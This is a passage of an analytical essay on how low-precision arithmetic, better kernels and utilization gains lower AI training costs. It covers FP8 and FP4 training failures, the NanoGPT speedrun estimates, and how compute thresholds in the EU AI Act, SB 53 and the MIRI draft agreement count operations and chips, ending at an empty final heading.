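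The *Apertus* (2025) project switched an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26% faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. The run looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially, and the developers went back to an earlier version without FP8. They later trained more stably in FP8 by rearranging the model's normalization layers, which reduced outliers.

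Larger models can also take longer to fail. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) tested standard designs with attention also in FP8, which DeepSeek had avoided. Versions of Llama 3 with 390 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights diverged (their loss shot up) after 0.7, 1.1 and 6.6 billion tokens. None of the standard designs got past 20 billion tokens.

Agrusa and colleagues saw the same pattern in FP4. Their 8-billion-weight model, with every layer in NVFP4, diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, although a similar recipe had worked for small models in short runs. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. The *Dory1.0-4B* run is a counterexample, since it trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens without keeping its first or last layers in higher precision. Its architecture normalizes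 numbers differently, so the need for high-precision layers may depend on the architecture. The developers also switched to BF16 for the rest of training shortly after the learning rate began to fall.

Testing a new number format can take a lot of compute. For example, training an 8-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Testing ZeRO took only a few training steps because the method is exact, so it shouldn't change what the network learns.

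The 550-billion-weight Ultra run diverged twice. The first failure came after about 8 trillion tokens, because NVIDIA had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. Two extra parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, contributed gradients with a weight of only 0.05 each, and BF16 rounded those contributions away. Returning to FP32 sums fixed the problem, so the 4-bit format wasn't the direct cause. The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 shortly before it didn't help, which counts against 4-bit arithmetic as the cause, although earlier rounding might already have affected the weights. NVIDIA never found the cause, but avoided the failure by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early.

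### Mismatched software in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, a model often goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in successful answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with one set of software, built for speed, and update the weights with another. Both start from the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

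Differences between the token probabilities computed by the training and sampling software matter because the learning formulas assume that the model being trained generated the answers. Small differences also compound over a long answer. If the training software made every token 0.1% more probable than the sampling software did, a 1,000-token answer would come out 2.7 times as probable. Real errors vary in direction, so they partly cancel.

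Researchers had designed algorithms to correct for the mismatch between training and inference, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching the number format from BF16 to FP16 worked better. With a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, the switch made training more stable and let it continue for longer. A basic algorithm in FP16 did better than every algorithm tested in BF16, including those with corrections. Both formats have 16 bits, so the improvement came from moving three bits from the exponent to the fraction. Developers had mostly chosen BF16 for its range, which matters less here than precision.

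Reinforcement learning can become unstable when training uses FP8. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that generating answers in FP8 was safe as long as training stayed in BF16. When training also used FP8, the model's choice of tokens typically became abnormally random after about 100 steps, and the model performed much worse than the BF16 version. Finer scales reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Loosening one of the algorithm's limits on updates stopped the surge in randomness, but the model then earned lower scores and wrote shorter answers.

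*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to use the same rounded expert weights in training and sampling. After the main training stage, the training software rounds the experts' master weights from FP32 to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. The conversion to FP8 loses no information, and the sampling software uses the FP4 weights directly. The model therefore learns to perform well with the same rounded weights it uses to generate answers.

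### Same weights, same loss or same behavior?

The evidence suggests that training at lower precision gives nearly the same loss and similar average benchmark scores, but not identical weights. In Nemotron 3 Super, the weights differed in more than their last digits. Whole groups of weights in some expert layers shrank toward zero, and by the end of training 7% of the model's weights had gradients of exactly zero. NVIDIA investigated this using the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. After a trillion tokens, the NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients as the BF16 version, because FP4 rounded very small gradients to zero. Switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal. The BF16 version developed a similar pattern without any FP4 training, but only after about 10 trillion tokens.

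The loss gap to BF16 is small, but too large to be explained by variation between runs. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their two models three times with the same recipe, and the final training losses differed by at most 0.06%. The gaps to BF16 were more than ten times as large.

Benchmarks don't show a consistent loss of ability. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model scored as follows after 10 trillion tokens:

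| Average score | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Math | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Code | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

The largest drop is in code, at about 5% of the score. NVIDIA suspects noise, and code scores varied by 6 to 7% in the repeated runs by Agrusa and colleagues, with no change in recipe. But that much noise would also hide a real drop of a few percent. Nemotron 3 Super gives somewhat better evidence, because when NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to an 8-bit format late in training, the loss improved but none of the benchmark scores showed a lasting gain.

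Models with equal scores can still behave differently. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a finished model in BF16 with a version converted to NVFP4 for release, which separates the effect of rounding in use from that of rounding during training. Both versions solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the NVFP4 version wrote about 5% fewer tokens per attempt. The NVFP4 version scored lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work (22.1% versus 24.4%), and higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks (19.1% versus 17.2%).

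## How much of the fall in training cost came from systems work?

On fixed hardware, the gains from saving operations and from performing them faster multiply:

**speedup = reduction in operations × gain in operations per second**

The first factor is FLOP efficiency, and researchers often call the second the non-FLOP gain. Comparing costs across years adds a third factor, the falling price of hardware. Few researchers have tried to separate these factors for a single model, and the best data come from a contest to train a very small model.

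### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants try to train a model with 124 million active parameters (weights used for each token) to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s, according to a copy of the contest's record list on Ecosyste.ms. The baseline, Andrej Karpathy's 2024 GPT-2 training program llm.c, took 45 minutes. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors (METR, 2026).

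Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun may change the architecture, optimizer, kernels and number formats. The dataset and chips stay the same, so better data and cheaper hardware can't explain the speedup. But the records combine systems work with changes to the architecture and optimizer. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a new optimizer and extra connections between layers alongside an FP8 output layer and PyTorch's FlexAttention.

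In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach tried to measure how much of the speedup came from using fewer operations. He asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate how many tokens and FLOP each record-setting run had used, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in time. The two fell by almost the same factor. Over the whole contest, saving operations accounted for a speedup of about 28x, and non-FLOP gains for only about 1.1x.

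A 10% error in the FLOP estimates could erase the 1.1x gain from systems work or double it, but a rough check supports the conclusion that the gain was small. By January 2025, training was 14 times as fast as at the start, and the data it needed had fallen from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the first run needed 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP and the later one 5.4 × 10^17. Eight H100s at their BF16 peak could have performed 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP in the first run's 45 minutes and 1.5 × 10^18 in the later run's 3.2 minutes. Utilization was therefore about 35% in the first run and 36% in the later one.

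Gundlach points out that the contest's starting code, llm.c, already had fused kernels, FlashAttention and compilation, so the baseline already included much of the available systems gain. He also found a larger gap between FLOP and time in the contest's second track, which uses a model of about 350 million parameters. However, that comparison starts from a later record because the track's first record has no FLOP data.

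The 1.1x is also a net figure. METR credits the switch to FlexAttention with a 30% speedup, and Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, mentions a 9% gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch. Those two changes together would give 1.4x. FlexAttention may have saved some operations too, since it can skip blocks of the score matrix. But other changes probably lowered utilization. For example, an 86-second run spends a larger share of its time starting up and loading data. Some of the systems work would then have offset these losses.

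### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024

To look for systems gains from before the contest, Gundlach compared two training runs of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the cost at about $43,000, at $8 per device per hour. Gundlach allows for up to $50,000. In 2024 Karpathy matched the model in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s. The machine cost $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

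Gundlach divided out the two causes he could estimate. A TPU v3 device offered 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour, and he takes the H100 to offer 1,979 trillion for $3.44, so peak FLOP per dollar rose about 11-fold. Karpathy's run also needed about a third of the operations, because it reached the same accuracy with 30 billion tokens of educational text instead of roughly 100 billion tokens of web pages, many of them repeated. What remains is:

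**50,000 / (11 × 3 × 672) ≈ 2.25**

Gundlach attributes this 2.25x to non-FLOP gains. He warns that prices and epoch counts could easily be off by a factor of four, so the true figure might be negligible or fairly large. The result moves a good deal when one changes a single input:

| Assumptions | Non-FLOP gain |
|---|---|
| Gundlach's figures | 2.25x |
| Original cost of $43,000 instead of $50,000 | 1.9x |
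| $43,000, and OpenAI repeated its data 20 times instead of 10 | 0.97x |
| $50,000, and the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s | 4.5x |

OpenAI never published how many times the original run went through its data. The third row would mean that software got slightly worse over five years. Gundlach calls such results nonsensical and cites them as one reason not to assume 20 repetitions. That is sensible, but the choice of an input to the estimate then depended partly on an expectation about systems progress.

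The last row seems to deserve more weight than the others. The 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in Gundlach's calculation is the H100's FP8 peak. If Karpathy trained in plain BF16, the calculation overstates the hardware improvement by a factor of two and understates the software improvement by the same factor.

Comparing utilization gives a similar answer without using prices. If GPT-2 XL was trained on 100 billion tokens, it needed about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11% of what 32 TPU devices could perform in a week. Karpathy's run needed up to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 39% of what eight H100s could perform in a day in BF16. Utilization rose 3.6x, though this estimate also depends on the uncertain token count.

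### Old software on new chips

METR's post also reports Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707x total speedup on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2. His figure includes gains in operations per second from BF16 and FlashAttention. According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach both find that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6 to 1.7x a year, or 27 to 41x over seven years. To reach 707x, the chips must also have completed operations 17 to 26 times as fast. This range fits Gundlach's description of Whitfill's non-FLOP gains as substantial but smaller than the FLOP gains.

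That is several times the gain in Gundlach's comparison, and much of the difference probably comes from what each comparison holds fixed. Gundlach evaluates 2019 software on 2019 chips. The other comparison runs old and new methods on the same hardware, presumably the contest's H100s, whose speed comes largely from circuits the old methods may not use. On an A100, for instance, the Tensor Cores are 16 times as fast as the ordinary arithmetic units. Software that moves a calculation to the Tensor Cores can gain most of that speedup without reducing the number of operations. Gundlach's method counts the same gain as better hardware.

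The table sets the estimates side by side. Since the gains multiply, the last column measures shares on a logarithmic scale, where two tenfold gains each supply half of a hundredfold one:

| Comparison | Total gain | Part from systems work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, 2024–2026, same chips (Gundlach) | 31x | 1.1x | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2019–2024, cost (Gundlach) | 74x | 2.25x | 19% |
| GPT-2 and nanochat, 2019–2026, cost (Byrnes) | 600x | 2.5x | 14% |
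| GPT-2 and the speedrun, 2019–2026, same chips (Whitfill, in METR) | 707x | 17–26x | 43–50% |

The third row is the untested split Byrnes offered as a plausibility check, so its agreement with the second row adds little evidence. The last row relies on a footnote and a growth rate rounded to one decimal place. Even so, the answer clearly depends on the method. Systems work explains perhaps a fifth of the fall in training cost, and hardware and FLOP efficiency explain most of it. But systems work may be about as important as everything else researchers improved if we ask how slowly today's chips would train with 2019 software.

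### Utilization in large runs

The speedrun hardly tests parallelism, which matters most in large runs, because its 124-million-parameter model fits easily on each of the eight chips in one machine. Gundlach raises this issue when he asks why companies invest so much in gains that look so small. He answers that much of this work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because the largest models would be impractical to train without it. He adds that reinforcement learning still has major utilization problems, and neither GPT-2 comparison covers that stage.

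For large models, the main public evidence is the utilization that developers report. A commenter who disputed an earlier version of Byrnes's post collected all the figures below except the one for GPT-3:

| Run | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 20% |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
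| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4, 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

Byrnes had suggested that optimizations could contribute up to 20x. The commenter replied that utilization had varied by less than 2x in six years, and that most optimization at scale only offsets growing communication overhead. He added that FlashAttention's threefold speedup applies to attention, not to the whole training step.

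His list understates the improvement because it starts from a single chip, which lost no time communicating with other chips. GPT-3 is a better baseline. It took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and OpenAI's 10,000 V100s could have performed 1.6 × 10^24 in the 14.8 days the run lasted, so utilization was just under 20%. Utilization doubled from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1. The Llama 4 figure also needs care because it compares the run's speed with the H100's BF16 peak. The same speed would be about 20% of the FP8 peak.

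A chip in the Llama 3.1 run completed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, compared with 24.5 trillion in the GPT-3 run. This 16-fold gain is the product of a 7.9x increase in peak speed and an increase of about 2.1x in utilization. These numbers are fairly close to those from the GPT-2 XL comparison, and they come from runs with thousands of chips.

Byrnes's revised post keeps the 20x but now applies it only to a fixed model on a fixed set of chips, starting from a "sufficiently early slapdash implementation". He thinks another 3x may still remain many months later, after the easy gains are gone. Neither number conflicts with the utilization figures, because developers don't start large runs with slapdash code.

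### How much room is left

Byrnes named full utilization and one-bit numbers as the ceilings. A BF16 run now at 40% utilization would gain 2.5x from reaching full utilization. Going from 16 bits to one would give another 16x if speed rose in proportion as numbers became shorter, for a combined gain of 40x.

The practical limits are much lower. Stanford's Hazy Research group (2023) reported 72% utilization when training GPT-style models with FlashAttention-2 on A100s. Even a matrix multiplication with no delays for data usually reaches only 80 to 85% of an H100's claimed peak, so a run at 40% utilization can gain at most about 2x.

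Lower-precision formats also speed up training less than their specifications suggest. In tests on Blackwell chips, NVIDIA found that its three FP8 methods ran a layer 1.54 to 1.74 times as fast as BF16. NVFP4 ran the forward pass's matrix multiplications 1.79 times as fast as MXFP8, the slowest of the three, compared with a theoretical 2 to 3 times. Multiplying 1.54 by 1.79 gives a speed about 2.8 times that of BF16. This estimate is optimistic because the 1.79 figure excludes the conversion to 4 bits and everything that isn't matrix multiplication, and because 4-bit training needs somewhat more data to reach the same loss.

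So a developer who now trains in BF16 at 40% utilization might gain 5 or 6x from systems work on the same Blackwell chips, if everything went well. Improvements in FLOP efficiency would yield the same gain in less than four years at Gundlach's rate of 1.6x a year. The ceiling argument therefore seems right as a case against extrapolating systems gains for a decade.

Systems work may continue to matter because the ceiling rises with every new chip. A kernel that performs 139 FLOP per byte could keep a V100's Tensor Cores fully busy. On an H100, which needs about 295, the same kernel would be limited to 47% of peak. FlashAttention-3, which was redesigned for the H100, ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on that chip as FlashAttention-2. Larger clusters also add communication and failures. A developer who had stopped improving software in 2020 would therefore have seen utilization fall, probably by a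 lot, while utilization in actual runs rose or held steady.

Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Nobody has measured how far utilization would have fallen without continued systems work. Whitfill's figure of 17 to 26x comes closest, but its baseline is the methods of 2019, and it covers a model that needs almost no communication between chips.

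The speedrun also gives some idea of how much labor further progress takes. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400. At that rate, doubling the speed would take 70 steps and about 1,100 hours. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, but found that neither the effort per contribution nor the average gain had changed much since January 2025. Progress in the contest as a whole has not yet leveled off, but most of the gains came from using fewer operations. METR finds that kernel improvements have become more common in the later records.

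### How fast FLOP efficiency improves

Any comparison with systems gains also depends on the rate of FLOP efficiency, and estimates of that rate disagree widely:

| Estimate | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer (Byrnes) | below about 1.3x |
| Small models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach) | 1.58x |
| GPT-2-sized models, 2019–2026, same data (Gundlach) | 1.61x |
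| The same, with better data and better use of it (Gundlach) | 2.2x |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8x |

Gundlach gets 1.61x a year by spreading the speedrun's FLOP gain of about 28x over the seven years since GPT-2. The contest achieved that gain in 22 months, which works out at more than 6x a year. METR's history of the contest supports using the longer period, because most of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged gave 6.7x, ideas they adapted gave 3.0x and ideas they invented gave 1.6x. The rate is still uncertain, even on Gundlach's own data. For 2019 to 2023, it implies a total gain of 6.77x, while his team's experiments with individual innovations predict 2.85x.

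*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from the finding by Ho and colleagues that FLOP efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from a model one at a time, Gundlach's team could account for less than 10x of this improvement at small scale. Their survey of other innovations added less than another 10x. Much of the remaining gap comes from changes whose advantage grows with compute, chiefly the move from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. A frontier developer would therefore have gained far more from the same discoveries than someone training small models.

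This makes it risky to apply the speedrun's rate to frontier models. Gundlach found that the contest's own innovations gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains for the smaller model. But an idea that helps only at larger scale would rarely succeed in a contest that fixes the model at 124 million parameters.

The 2.8x rate is very uncertain. The conference version of the study by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.5x and 64x. The interval they first published was much narrower.

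Some estimates are near the top of that range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, whose researchers drafted the proposed agreement to halt frontier AI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Weighting the capability levels subjectively gives 60x a year, and the median level gives 16x. The author expects about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200x. A critic objected that the results for single levels ranged from 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Developers who are catching up can also copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so their rate of progress may not match the rate at the frontier.

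The systems gains are smaller than most of these rates. Spread over five years, Gundlach's 2.25x is 1.18x a year, and his calculation with the BF16 peak gives 1.35x. The doubling of utilization between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 is 1.2x a year. Only Whitfill's comparison, at 1.5 to 1.6x, gives a systems gain as large as the lower estimates for FLOP efficiency. If FLOP efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a further 1.2x from systems work would make the yearly fall in cost 3.6x, before any change in hardware prices.

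## Which limits on training does systems efficiency weaken?

A limit on AI training must be set in terms of a quantity, such as operations, chip-hours or dollars. Faster software weakens the limit if it lets the same training use less of that quantity. Better kernels and lower-precision arithmetic barely affect a cap on operations, but they allow more training within a limit on time, money, energy or cluster size.

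### Six quantities a limit could use

The table shows how many times as many operations a developer could perform under the same limit after either raising utilization from 40% to 60% or switching from BF16 to FP8 at the same utilization.

| Limit on | Better kernels | FP8 instead of BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations, each counted once | 1x | 1x |
| Chip-hours | 1.5x | 2x |
| Cluster size, over a fixed period | 1.5x | 2x |
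| Money, at fixed prices | 1.5x | 2x |
| Energy | less than 1.5x | about 2x |
| Measured capability | no set number | no set number |

The run from the first section needs 702,000 chip-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization. Under a legal limit of 702,000 chip-hours, a developer could perform 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP by raising utilization to 60%, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP by switching to FP8. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, that doubling equals about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress.

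According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. At $2.65 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs $186 million on H100s in BF16 at 40% utilization, but only $74 million in FP8 at 50%. Better software could therefore have exempted a model from the bill without reducing the operations used to train it.

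Energy use is roughly proportional to chip-hours. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 702,000 chip-hours use at most about 491 megawatt-hours. Better kernels reduce energy use by a smaller percentage than they reduce chip-hours, because a chip draws more power while calculating than while waiting for data.

Cheaper training would not loosen a limit on what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use the number of training operations as a proxy. As a backup, the MIRI draft agreement, the example treaty in their paper, would let its technical body pause an approved run that showed worrying abilities. Cheaper training would still matter under a capability limit, because more developers could afford to train a model that broke it.

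### Counting operations in different formats

The MIRI draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, counted either in FP16-equivalent operations or in operations in the format used, whichever is higher. Scher and colleagues don't explain how to convert to FP16, but they rate chips by bit length, which would make one FP8 operation worth half an FP16 operation. A run of 10^24 FP8 operations would then count as 5 × 10^23 FP16-equivalent operations, or 10^24 operations in the format used. The higher count applies, so switching to FP8 does not loosen the cap.

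Low precision is even a slight disadvantage under this rule. The experiments on 4-bit training suggested that an FP4 operation is worth about 0.8 to 0.9 of a BF16 operation, but the two count equally toward the cap, while FP32 operations count double. A developer constrained only by the cap would therefore do best to train in BF16 and accept a longer running time.

A 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but it defines FLOP as 32-bit floating-point operations. It is unclear how an FP8 run would count:

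- Read literally, multiplications of 8-bit numbers do not count at all. The additions might, since training software often adds up the products in FP32, and additions are half of the operations in a matrix multiplication.
- If four FP8 operations equal one 32-bit operation, as their bit lengths suggest, the cap rises to 4 × 10^24.
- If "32-bit" only describes a typical operation, every FP8 operation counts once and the cap stays at 10^24.

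Converting by chip speed would loosen the cap much further. An A100's Tensor Cores do 16-bit arithmetic 16 times as fast as its ordinary units do 32-bit arithmetic, so even a BF16 run could be 16 times as large. By 2023, developers already trained most large language models in 16 bits, so the definition is ambiguous for almost every run the treaty is meant to restrict.

The laws now in force attach duties to large training runs instead of banning them. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate this total and, in an annex, tell providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A provider above the threshold can still argue that its model's capabilities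 don't create systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many AI chips can multiply 8-bit integers, so a threshold that counted only floating-point operations could miss some training. The definition doesn't weight operations by number format, so each one presumably counts once.

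A run of 10^24 operations would count as follows:

| Format | MIRI draft agreement | EU guidelines and, presumably, SB 53 | 2023 draft treaty, converting by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| BF16 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| FP8 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| FP4 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^23 |

### Repeated and missing operations

When providers report training compute, the European Commission lets them leave out operations that they repeat to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the total, so a provider could perform 1.33 × 10^25 operations and report 10^25.

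The MIRI draft agreement refers to the number of operations "done", which suggests that repeated operations count. If so, a developer who repeated the whole forward pass could use only 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP of the cap for useful training. The attention scores that FlashAttention recomputes would also count, though they are usually a small part of the total. SB 53's definition has no exception for repeated operations, so read literally, it would include them too.

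Counting repeated work penalizes a technique that adds nothing to what the model learns. But excluding repeated work requires someone to separate it from useful work, and a dishonest developer could label useful work as repeated. Inspectors under the MIRI draft agreement would have the training code, which would help them tell the difference.

The Commission suggests two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the hardware:

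**C = N × L × H × U**

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of each chip and U the utilization. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s. With an assumed 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so this one would be acceptable if the true utilization was between 35% and 65%. H and U must refer to the same number format. Combining the H100's BF16 peak with a utilization figure based on its FP8 peak would halve the estimate.

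The second method is the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per training token. This shortcut leaves out the operations that compare tokens in attention, which grow with context length. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the quantity of numbers that represents each token. The forward pass therefore takes about 24d² FLOP per token in each layer. With a causal mask and a context of n tokens, the average token attends to about n/2 others, which takes another 2nd FLOP. Relative to the shortcut's total, the missing part is:

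**2nd / 24d² = n / 12d**

When d is 8,192, the part the shortcut omits is 4% of the shortcut's total at 4,096 tokens but 133% at 131,072. The Commission recommends the shortcut only for large models, which its footnote defines as those with far more than n/12 parameters. Practically every language model meets that definition. But by the calculation above, d, not the parameter count, needs to be much larger than n/12, which rules out the shortcut for many long-context runs.

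FlashAttention could therefore help a developer perform many operations that the shortcut doesn't count, because it makes long contexts practical. The effect on most totals should be small, because developers usually train on long texts for only a short part of the run. Providers must also stay within the 30% margin whichever method they use.

These details matter only if providers report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

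### Rating chips in H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft agreement also limits hardware. Chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Smaller clusters could stay outside these facilities, but the 10^24 FLOP cap would still apply to them. The cluster limit is meant to make a secret training run above the cap impractically slow.

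Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bits per input number**

Multiplying the H100's speed in teraFLOP/s, which counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, by the number of bits gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. The values are almost equal because halving the bits doubles the chip's speed.

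U.S. export rules have used TPP since 2023 to help decide which chips need a license, with a main threshold of 4,800. TPP measures what a chip could do at full speed, so better software never changes a chip's rating. This makes it easy for customs officers to classify a chip from its specifications, but software can also make a cluster much better at training without moving it any closer to a TPP limit.

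The two definitions of an H100-equivalent can give different results for newer chips. NVIDIA's GB300 multiplies FP4 numbers six times as fast as BF16 numbers. TPP is speed times bit length, so the GB300's TPP is 1.5 times as high in FP4 as in BF16. If regulators rated GB300s by their 16-bit speed, a cluster rated at 16 H100-equivalents could perform 1.5 times as many FP4 operations as a cluster given the same rating by FP4 TPP. The U.S. export rules avoid this problem by using a chip's highest TPP in any format. The MIRI draft agreement adds up the TPP of the chips in a cluster but doesn't specify the format.

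A limit on plain operations per second becomes stricter rather than weaker when new chips add faster low-precision circuits, if regulators use a chip's fastest format. The former U.S. Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting requirements for clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in BF16 but only about 50,500 in FP8.

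### How long 16 H100-equivalents take

The time a permitted cluster needs for a run of C operations is:

**time = C / (16 × P × u)**

P is the peak speed of one H100-equivalent in the chosen format, and u is the utilization. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and 50% utilization. Sixteen H100s then perform 16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5, or 1.58 × 10^16, operations per second. They need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP, the size above which the MIRI draft agreement requires approval, and two years for 10^24. Other assumptions give different times:

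| Format | Utilization | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50% | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| FP8 | 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP8 | 75% | 4.9 days | 16 months |
| FP4 | 50% | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| FP4 | 75% | 2.4 days | 8 months |

The FP4 rows assume a cluster with the same total TPP as 16 H100s. One H100's TPP of 15,824 would correspond to 3,956 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, twice the FP8 speed. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so the cluster would need newer chips, such as the B200. All the rows assume that the chips run without interruption and that the developer already knows which settings work.

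Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Llama 4's training run reached about 20% of the H100's FP8 peak. At that speed, 16 H100s would need five years. A small cluster should do better because it loses less time to communication. But 75% of the FP8 peak would be exceptional, since even a single matrix multiplication usually reaches only 80 to 85%.

One year in FP4 is also optimistic for current software. The tests on Blackwell chips suggested that FP4 could make training up to about 2.8 times as fast as BF16. At that speedup, a run that would reach 40% utilization in BF16 would reach only 28% of the FP4 peak and take about 21 months. The two-year estimate is therefore close to what a skilled team could achieve with FP4 today, and better kernels could cut the time to about a year. A model also learns slightly less per operation in FP4, so it would end up a little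 weaker than one trained in BF16 with 10^24 FLOP.

### What the memory limit adds

A cluster also exceeds the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, this is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights, ignoring the space for intermediate results. The example run's 17 billion weights need only 272 GB, so the memory limit wouldn't prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP on one cluster, and the times in the table still apply.

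Memory can be the tighter constraint on newer chips. Each GB300 has 288 GB, so five would exceed the memory limit, although rating the chips by their 16-bit speed would allow six. In this case, the memory limit happens to remove the difference between the two definitions. Four GB300s need about a year to perform 10^24 operations in FP4 at 50% utilization.

Software can weaken the memory limit too. Training in FP4 saves little memory by itself, because the master weights and optimizer state usually stay in 32 bits. But if a developer stored the optimizer's two running averages in 16 bits, memory use would fall from 16 bytes per weight to 12, and the largest model that fits would grow from 80 billion weights to about 107 billion. The limit also covers only the memory of AI chips, so a developer could keep the optimizer state in a server's ordinary memory, though this would slow training somewhat.

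Scher and colleagues added the memory limit mainly to make it harder to split a forbidden run across several small clusters. With DiLoCo, each cluster normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so the cluster's memory limits the model's size. The MIRI draft agreement already forbids this arrangement, because it treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, but inspectors would have to find the clusters before they could enforce the ban. Four such clusters training in FP8 at 50% utilization could perform 10^24 operations in six months, though DiLoCo's penalty would waste some of that work.

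In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests a memory limit as a first response to distributed training. If that were not enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, which would require more intrusive tracking.

### Setting limits that last

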